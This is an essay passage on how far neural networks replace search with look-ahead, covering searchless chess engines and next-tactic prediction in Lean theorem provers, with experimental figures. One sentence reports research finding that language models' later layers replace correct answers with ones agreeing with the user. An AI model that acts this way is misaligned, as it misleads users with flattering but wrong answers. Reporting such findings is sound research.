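The strength of engines that play without search is another measure of how much calculation one pass through a network can replace. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations. It estimates how good the position would be after each legal move and plays the best one, so it explicitly looks one move ahead. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report that this transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in Lichess blitz but only 2299 in a tournament of engines. They consider "grandmaster" too strong a label for any of these networks.

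Stockfish's evaluations assume that accurate play follows. A sacrifice may win only if the next four moves are exact, so Stockfish can rate it much higher than it is worth to a network that has to find those moves without search.

The strongest network that plays from a single pass is rated 2374. It uses Chessformer, the design by Monroe and colleagues that also underlies Maia-3, and learned from Leela's visit counts. Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search prepares the network poorly for playing without one, for two reasons. The visit counts only roughly indicate which move would win most often when the network plays on by itself. The training games also contain positions that a player with search reaches, while a weaker player without search makes mistakes and ends up in other positions.

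To correct both, they continued training the network on games it played against itself without search, rewarding good results and penalising it for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising. They also trained a separate copy only on puzzles.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2400 or above | Change in playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | |
| After self-play without search | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 points |
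| After training on puzzles | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 points |

The 17-point gain came from the best of many settings, so Miłosz and colleagues warn that it is partly luck. After 2,000 training steps, correcting the mismatch had made little difference. Longer training might do more, but the new training mostly reordered moves the network already considered. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the solution was its second choice, and the new training recovered almost no solutions that the original had rated below about 5%.

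The puzzle-trained copy solved the most puzzles but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Its design differs from Leela's, but the result suggests that the caution Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's late layers helps a great deal in real games. It also means that puzzle-solving skill, the basis for nearly all the evidence of look-ahead, is a poor measure of playing strength.

Chessformer's accuracy falls as mates get longer, from 98.8% on mates in two to 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. The network runs a new forward pass at each move, so only the first pass has to account for the full mate. If a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the right first move, the network finds that first move about $58.0/77.2 = 75\%$ of the time. That is impressive for one pass, though many first moves are checks, which a heuristic could find.

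### Training on the line as well as the move

Leela's developers can run enormous numbers of searches, but with less data, leaving out the derivation hurts performance more. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), Ye, Wu and colleagues trained networks with 7 million parameters on positions from 10,000 games, labelled with Stockfish's choices. A network trained to output only the next move matched Stockfish in 22.1% of test positions. One trained to also output the three moves and positions that Stockfish expected to follow matched it in 41.3%.

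The second network fills in the whole sequence over 20 passes and can revise the first move in light of the later ones, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation. An ordinary transformer that wrote the move first and the line afterwards matched 27.4%. That smaller gain fits Wu and colleagues' finding that losses on later tokens can shape earlier computation.

With ten times as many games, the network trained only on moves reached 36.6% and the one trained on the line reached 48.7%. The gap shrank from 19 points to 12, so more examples of moves alone partly made up for the missing line. These small networks are far weaker than Leela, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close completely with still more games.

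### From chess to text

The studies of Leela suggest that its network does something between general search and recalling memorised tactics. It has reusable parts that follow forcing lines about three to five moves deep, counting both players' turns, and that sometimes compare lines. Nobody has shown that it does this in quiet positions. The results may not apply to networks trained on human games, such as Maia-3, which these studies didn't examine.

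Training on text probably produces less look-ahead than Leela's training, for three reasons. Every position in Leela's data comes with a target produced by search, while answers that depend on a long derivation are rare in text. A network can naturally represent a future chess move at the square where the piece will land, but an intermediate result in an argument has no such natural place. Leela's targets also become harder gradually, because each search starts from a recent network's predictions, whereas web text lacks the short-to-long order that helped the networks of Yao and colleagues.

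Jenner and colleagues present their result as proof that complex look-ahead can arise in a network nobody designed to do it, but say it allows no immediate conclusions about language models. GPT-6 Astra's success at solving chess puzzles without written reasoning doesn't show whether it looks ahead as Leela does.

The override may carry over more easily, since any network trained on average loss learns general preferences. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it could be worse in language models trained by reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Leela's search corrects its network's preferences by passing results back through the tree. With a budget of 2,048 positions, the full engine finds the winning first move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles. A language model that samples chains of thought finds a correct one only as often as its learned preferences allow, which was also true of the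 parity networks of Tsilivis and colleagues. Other researchers have found correct answers in a language model's middle layers that later layers replaced with answers that followed false examples in the prompt or agreed with the user. Sandmann and colleagues consider it an open question whether later layers also override answers that a model has derived, for example in mathematics.

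## Predicting the next step of a formal proof

Nobody can rerun the thinking that led a mathematician to a proof, the way researchers can rerun the search behind one of Leela's training targets. But with formal proofs, if a network proposes a step that the author didn't take, Lean can check whether the step is valid and, eventually, whether it leads to a complete proof.

### Proof states and tactics

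While someone writes a proof, Lean maintains a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. A tactic is a command that changes this state. If the goal is "A and B", the tactic `constructor` replaces it with two goals, A and B. If the goal follows from known inequalities by simple arithmetic, `linarith` proves it. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

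In next-tactic prediction, a network reads the proof state as text and writes a tactic. It is trained by imitation learning, like a policy network in chess, to minimize the log loss on the tactic in the recorded proof. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 231,240 examples of states and tactics from Mathlib. A chess position usually allows a few dozen legal moves, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression.

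### The proof about primes, step by step

Mathlib's proof that for every $n$ there is a prime $p \ge n$ is a single nested expression. The table shows how the same argument might look as a series of tactics, with simplified notation.

| Step | Goal | Tactic | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some prime is at least $n$ | `use` | Proposes $p$, the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$ |
| 2 | $n \le p$, and $p$ is prime | `have` | Records that $p$ is prime, from a library lemma |
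| 3 | $n \le p$, and $p$ is prime | `refine` | Uses that fact for the second half of the goal |
| 4 | $n \le p$ | `by_contra` | Assumes $p < n$ and looks for a contradiction |
| 5 | Contradiction | `have` | Records that $p$ divides $n!$, since $p < n$ |
| 6 | Contradiction | `have` | Records that $p$ divides 1, since it divides $n!$ and $n!+1$ |
| 7 | Contradiction | `exact` | Cites the lemma that no prime divides 1 |

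The proof state nearly determines most of these steps. After step 1, the goal is to prove that $p$ is prime, and Mathlib has a lemma for that. The contradiction takes a little more thought, but by then the state contains a factorial and a number smaller than $n$, and another lemma connects the two.

Step 1 is different because it contains the idea behind the whole proof. The words "some prime" call for a tactic such as `use`, but the state mentions only $n$, and nothing in it suggests a factorial. A network can therefore predict the tactic's name and still miss the idea, which is in the expression that follows. Lean also accepts `use n + 1` without warning, even though the remaining goal, that $n+1$ is prime, is false for most $n$.

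A network that predicted the other six steps but never proposed the factorial would be right on 86% of the steps but would never find this proof.

### How search makes up for weak prediction

Provers usually combine next-tactic prediction with best-first search. The network proposes, for example, 32 tactics for the current state. Lean applies each one and discards those that fail. The search then chooses the most promising unexplored state, typically the one reached by tactics with the highest total log probability, and repeats until no goals remain or time runs out.

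Suppose, with invented figures, that two networks give each routine step in the table a probability of 90%, but one gives the factorial step 1% and the other gives it 20%. The next table shows how often each network would find the proof if it sampled tactics independently and the search explored every branch.

| Tactics sampled per state | Factorial step at 1% | Factorial step at 20% |
|---|---|---|
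| 1 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 100% |

With one sample per state, the second network succeeds 20 times as often as the first, but with 512 samples the two succeed about equally often, even though the first gives the key step a low probability. A prover's pass rate, the share of theorems it completes, is therefore a poor measure of how well the network predicts steps that the state doesn't force, especially when the search is large.

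Real searches can't explore every branch, and their scoring penalizes unusual ideas. A step with 1% probability lowers a branch's score by 6.6 bits. A dead end of six steps with 50% probability each lowers it by only 6 bits, so the search would continue with the dead end first.

Lin and colleagues tested a network with 7 billion parameters on miniF2F, a set of 244 school and competition problems written in Lean. It proved 13.5% of them when the search tried one tactic per state and 30.7% when it tried 32, so more than half of its successes with 32 tactics depended on having alternatives. Trying 64 tactics did not improve the result.

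### GPT-f, proof terms and lemma retrieval

Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced this combination of a language model and best-first search in 2020 with GPT-f. GPT-f wrote proofs in Metamath, an older formal language with much smaller steps than Lean's. It proved about 56% of the theorems held out from training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system.

Jesse Michael Han and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach to Lean with a method called proof artifact co-training (PACT). When Lean processes a tactic proof, it builds a proof term, a complete expression that contains every inference, including those that a tactic like `linarith` finds by itself. They trained a network to predict tactics and also to do exercises on proof terms, such as filling in a missing part or naming the next lemma. The share of held-out theorems it proved rose from 32% to 48%.

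This is a fairly direct case of a network benefiting from steps that the usual record omits. But a proof term only fills in the logic, so it shows exactly why $n!+1$ works without recording how anyone thought of it.

LeanDojo (2023), a set of tools by Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, includes ReProver, a prover that looks up potentially relevant lemmas in Mathlib before it predicts a tactic. ReProver proved 51.2% of test theorems, against 47.6% for the same network without retrieval. On theorems whose recorded proofs used lemmas that had never appeared in a training proof, the figures fell to 26.3% and 23.2%. Such theorems may also be harder in other ways, but the drop suggests that next-tactic prediction largely teaches a network which lemmas go with which kinds of goal. This knowledge is useful for steps 2 to 7 but much less useful for step 1.

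### Adding the thoughts that formal proofs leave out

Lin and colleagues observe that people think before each step of a proof, and that none of this thinking appears in the Lean code. They apply the latent-variable equation to each step, so that the probability of a tactic is a sum over the possible thoughts behind it. Even GPT-4 was bad at producing suitable thoughts from the state alone, so they generated the thoughts in hindsight, as others have done for ordinary text. They showed GPT-4 a state and the tactic a person had used there, and asked for the reasoning that would lead to that tactic. The prompt told GPT-4 to start from the goal and not to mention the tactic.

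In one state, the goal is to prove that "$n$ and $a$ are not both nonzero" means the same as "$n$ is zero or $a$ is zero". The recorded tactic simplifies the goal using three named lemmas. GPT-4's thought is that the negation of an "and" is an "or" of the negations, which is the mathematical content of the step.

The researchers fine-tuned a network on about 52,000 such thoughts to write a thought and then a tactic. They then ran it 32 times on each of a set of theorems from the library and also trained it on the proofs that Lean accepted. The next table gives pass rates on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem for two starting networks of the same size.

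| Training | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics only | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Tactics, plus the network's own successful proofs | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| Thoughts and tactics | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Thoughts and tactics, plus the network's own successful proofs | 34.0% | 45.5% |

Comparing the second row with the fourth isolates the effect of the thoughts, which add 3.3 points for one network and 2.5 for the other, or eight and six problems respectively. The gain was larger on a sample of 320 Mathlib theorems, where the weaker network's pass rate rose from 30.6% with tactics only to 35.6% with thoughts, and to 39.4% after two rounds of training on its own proofs.

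Thoughts helped the weaker network more when it had more attempts at each problem. With a single attempt per problem, it proved 20.9% of miniF2F without thoughts and 21.7% with them, a difference of about two problems. With 64 attempts, it proved 30.3% without thoughts and 36.1% with them. Lin and colleagues think that thoughts make the network's attempts more varied. If so, thoughts help mainly by leading the network to try different tactics, and do little to improve its first guess at a proof. This is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the network has learned to work out what to do next.

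The published thoughts support a cautious reading. For one competition problem, which asks for a proof that $x=13$, the network's four thoughts are mostly restatements of the goal and remarks that algebra will help. Four general-purpose tactics then complete the proof. Another thought contains a calculation error, but the proof is correct because a Lean tactic does the calculation. In a third problem, the network has to supply a number $p$ that satisfies an inequality, and its thought correctly gives $p=0$. This step is like choosing $n!+1$, but far easier. None of the versions in the breakdown by difficulty solved any of the 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an unforced step is most likely to matter.

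### Estimating how many steps remain

A predictor that chooses one tactic at a time may lack information about whether the proof is progressing. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters to estimate how many steps remain. They collected proofs that ReProver had found by search and took the shortest one for each theorem. Most of these proofs were one or two steps long, so the team kept only 1% of those with up to five steps and all of those with more than 20.

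The network predicted the exact number of remaining steps 62.5% of the time when given only the current state, and 75.8% of the time when also given the earlier tactics. The average error fell from 5.08 steps to 3.15.

The network has to predict the length of one particular proof, and George and colleagues suggest that the history helps to show which technique that proof uses. The history shouldn't matter for predicting whether a goal is provable, because that depends only on the state. Earlier positions probably helped Maia-3 predict chess moves for a similar reason. In both cases, a strategy may run through several steps without being fully revealed by the state alone.

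At least part of the gain has a simpler explanation. A proof that already has 20 tactics is one of the long proofs, and the network can learn this by counting. Also, since correct predictions add nothing to the average error, the wrong ones must be off by about $3.15/0.242 = 13$ steps on average. A network that was measuring the distance to the end should more often be wrong by one or two. Being either exactly right or far off looks more like recognising a familiar kind of proof.

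Adding the estimates to the usual score with a weight of 20% raised ReProver's pass rate on Mathlib theorems from 41.4% to 45.2%. When the search used only the estimated number of steps, it proved 18.5%. So the network has learned something about overall progress, but not enough to choose between tactics without the predictor.

### Changing only the opening

If a prover can carry out a strategy but doesn't choose it, forcing the opening step should reveal this. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, ran this test on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes a whole proof without seeing the intermediate states. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking the proofs.

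Burton compared ordinary sampling with a fixed schedule of 15 openings. The openings were common tactics such as `simp`, `intro` and `norm_num`, plus one empty opening. The later attempts also included short hints in English. The table gives the number of miniF2F problems solved, out of 244.

| Attempts per problem | Ordinary sampling | Fixed openings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
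| 64 | 42 | 60 |

The last 32 ordinary attempts solved nothing new. The calculation with 512 samples assumed that the key step always has some chance of coming up, but this prover's samples were often nearly identical. Its 64 attempts at a problem typically began with only one or two different tactics, and on almost half the problems every attempt began with the same tactic.

The gain came from the content of the openings, because rewording the instructions left the score at 38 and adding meaningless comments lowered it to 25. Calling Lean's automatic tactics explains only part of the gain, since the forced opening essentially completed the proof by itself in about one in eight of the newly solved problems. In the rest, the network had to continue with substantive steps of its own. It could complete these proofs, but it gave their openings too little probability.

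Training by log loss should make this failure less likely, since a network has a very high loss whenever authors use an opening to which it gave almost no probability. Reinforcement learning applies no such penalty and rewards any opening that works, so a network can settle on one. Burton likewise attributes the narrowing to reinforcement learning, partly because Goedel-Prover, which learned only from example proofs, did worse with the fixed openings. Over three runs, it solved an average of 88 problems with them and 98 with ordinary sampling.

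That comparison is not very strong, as Burton acknowledges. Goedel-Prover was already a much better prover, so it had less to gain, and a stronger prover trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, went only from 126 to 127. The version of V1.5 from before reinforcement learning proved nothing, so we can't tell from it whether its openings were more varied. These tests are also noisy. Goedel-Prover solved between 90 and 102 problems with the same prompt and different random seeds, a spread of 12, which is larger than the six to eight problems that thoughts added in Lean-STaR.

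The openings that helped were also generic. Starting with `intro` is routine, and nothing in the schedule resembles proposing $n!+1$. Of the 17 problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gained with 16 attempts, 15 were ones that other provers usually solved without help. It solved none of the 117 problems that no other prover in the comparison had solved. However, with the fixed openings, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three problems that no prover had solved with ordinary sampling, and two of them were Olympiad problems.

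### Proof ideas at two levels of detail

A generic opening doesn't supply an idea, so a natural next step is to train a network to predict the idea itself. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes a way to do this, representing the idea behind a proof as a one-sentence coarse idea and a detailed plan of several sentences. For the theorem about primes, the coarse idea might be to find a number that no prime up to $n$ divides. The detailed plan might name $n!+1$ and outline the contradiction.

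A single network learns three tasks. The first is to write a detailed plan from a theorem and its finished proof, then compress that plan into a coarse idea. The second is to predict the coarse idea from the theorem alone, then expand it into a plan. The third is to predict the next tactic within a best-first search, given the theorem, the coarse idea, the plan and the current proof state.

Training starts with 15,000 Mathlib proofs for which a separate language model, GPT-5.4 mini, has written the plans. After that, the network writes the plans for new proofs itself. It produces several candidates for each proof, and the solver tries to prove the theorem with each candidate while the original proof stays hidden. If $M$ of $N$ attempts succeed, with an average of $\ell$ tactics, the candidate's score is

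$$\frac{M}{N} + \frac{\eta}{\ell} - \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are constants and the penalty applies if the coarse idea isn't sufficiently shorter than the plan. The network trains on the best candidate if its score is high enough, and on the proof that the solver found with it. It then repeats the process on more proofs.

Simon and colleagues have written the software but leave the experiments to future work. Their design does address the problem with step 1. Next-tactic training gives the network one chance per proof to learn where $n!+1$ comes from, in the middle of a tactic. The new method would train the network separately to predict the idea and to turn the idea into tactics.

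The scoring favours plans that help the solver, and the most helpful plan gives away the answer. "Consider $n!+1$" would score very well, although nobody could be expected to produce it from the theorem without already knowing the proof. The prompts ask for ideas that someone could have followed from the start, but the score doesn't enforce this. Simon and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance whether ideas obtained in hindsight are suitable prediction targets. They also warn that the solver might learn to ignore the ideas.

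### Provers that plan in ordinary language

The strongest recent provers write informal mathematics before formal steps. *Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes a system that proved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, a score equivalent to a gold medal. For each action in its search, Aristotle's network produces a hidden chain of thought and then writes tactics with English comments. The comments matter because they remain available at later steps, while the hidden reasoning does not.

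The developers forced the network to write comments early in training. Later, reinforcement learning alone was enough to keep them, and the team takes this as confirmation that they help. That is plausible, but the comments could also have persisted because they do no harm, and removing them would be a better test. Like the progress estimator, Aristotle's network receives the earlier steps as well as the state. The team found that this made it less likely to go in circles.

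A separate part of Aristotle writes an informal proof of the whole theorem, breaks it into a sequence of lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas first. If the theorem is still unproved, the system revises the list based on which lemmas it proved. For the theorem about primes, one lemma might be that no prime up to $n$ divides $n!+1$. Once this lemma is available, `use` with a factor of $n!+1$ is nearly forced. The idea of considering $n!+1$ now comes from the informal proof, which the network can learn to write from the much larger body of mathematics in ordinary language.

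*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model from Google, instead of a specialised prover. For each goal, the system writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and corrects it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it drafts an informal plan with new lemmas and repeats the process for each lemma. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On 60 Olympiad-style problems, it solved 83.3% of the easier half and 56.7% of the harder half. Gemini by itself, writing the whole Lean proof in one go, solved 20.0% and 3.3% with 128 attempts per problem.

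Kung and colleagues found that repeated correction helped much more than a correct informal proof. When they gave Gemini such a proof and asked it only to translate, it still solved 20.0% of the easier half of the problems and 3.3% of the harder half. The average success rate per attempt stayed at 4.6% on the easier half and rose only from 0.2% to 0.8% on the harder half. The proof was not enough because the model couldn't reliably write long, valid Lean code in one attempt. By contrast, one attempt followed by up to 20 revisions solved 36.6% of the easier problems. The team didn't test the full system without its informal steps, so how much those steps contribute is unknown.

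A proof step can also be valid without contributing any idea. Kung and colleagues ran the system without the part that reviews proposed lemmas, on the Putnam problem that had taken it longest. The system unfolded the definitions in its goal, folded them back up and proposed a lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted the plan because the goal follows from itself. Eight runs without the review failed to solve the problem.

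### What next-step prediction can show about proof ideas

Predictors are best judged on the steps that the proof state doesn't force. Averages over all steps mostly reflect the forced ones, and pass rates also depend on the search. Counting only the author's choice as correct would be wrong too, since in a proof that some prime exceeds $n$, the product of the primes up to $n$, plus 1, works as well as $n!+1$. Because Lean can check proofs, a strong prover could instead try to finish the proof from each opening the predictor proposes. The score would be the total probability the predictor gave to the openings that succeed. A predictor that gave these openings 20% would have learned far more than one that gave them 1%, even if both eventually found a proof.

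A high figure could still come from recall, because proofs with $n!+1$ appear in so many textbooks. A variant of the theorem would help to separate recall from understanding, such as proving that for every $n$ and every positive $m$, there is a prime at least as large as $n$ that doesn't divide $m$. Copying the factorial step fails here. If $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 5, the smallest prime factor of $4!+1=25$ is 5, which divides $m$. A prover that had learned to add 1 to a common multiple would use something like $m \cdot n!+1$, which here is 121 and gives the prime 11. The original theorem would have to be missing from the library, because otherwise the prover could apply it to get a prime larger than both $n$ and $m$.

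Even this would show only that the network produces the right step in new cases. It wouldn't show whether the network anticipates the contradiction in steps 4 to 7 when it proposes the number, or has just learned that theorems of this form go with numbers of that form. The evidence from Lean-STaR, LeanProgress and Burton's experiments comes entirely from outputs (tactics, written thoughts, estimated lengths and pass rates). The written thoughts don't settle the question, because a proof can succeed after a vague or wrong thought.

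Answering that question requires experiments like those on Leela. Formal proofs suit such experiments because Lean records the exact state after every tactic, so researchers could train a probe to test whether the network already represents the later fact that $p$ divides 1 when it writes the factorial. They could then disturb that representation and see whether the network still proposes $n!+1$. If it did, it would probably be recalling the step or matching a pattern. If it switched to a number that doesn't work, while its routine steps stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it had used the later contradiction to choose $n!+1$.
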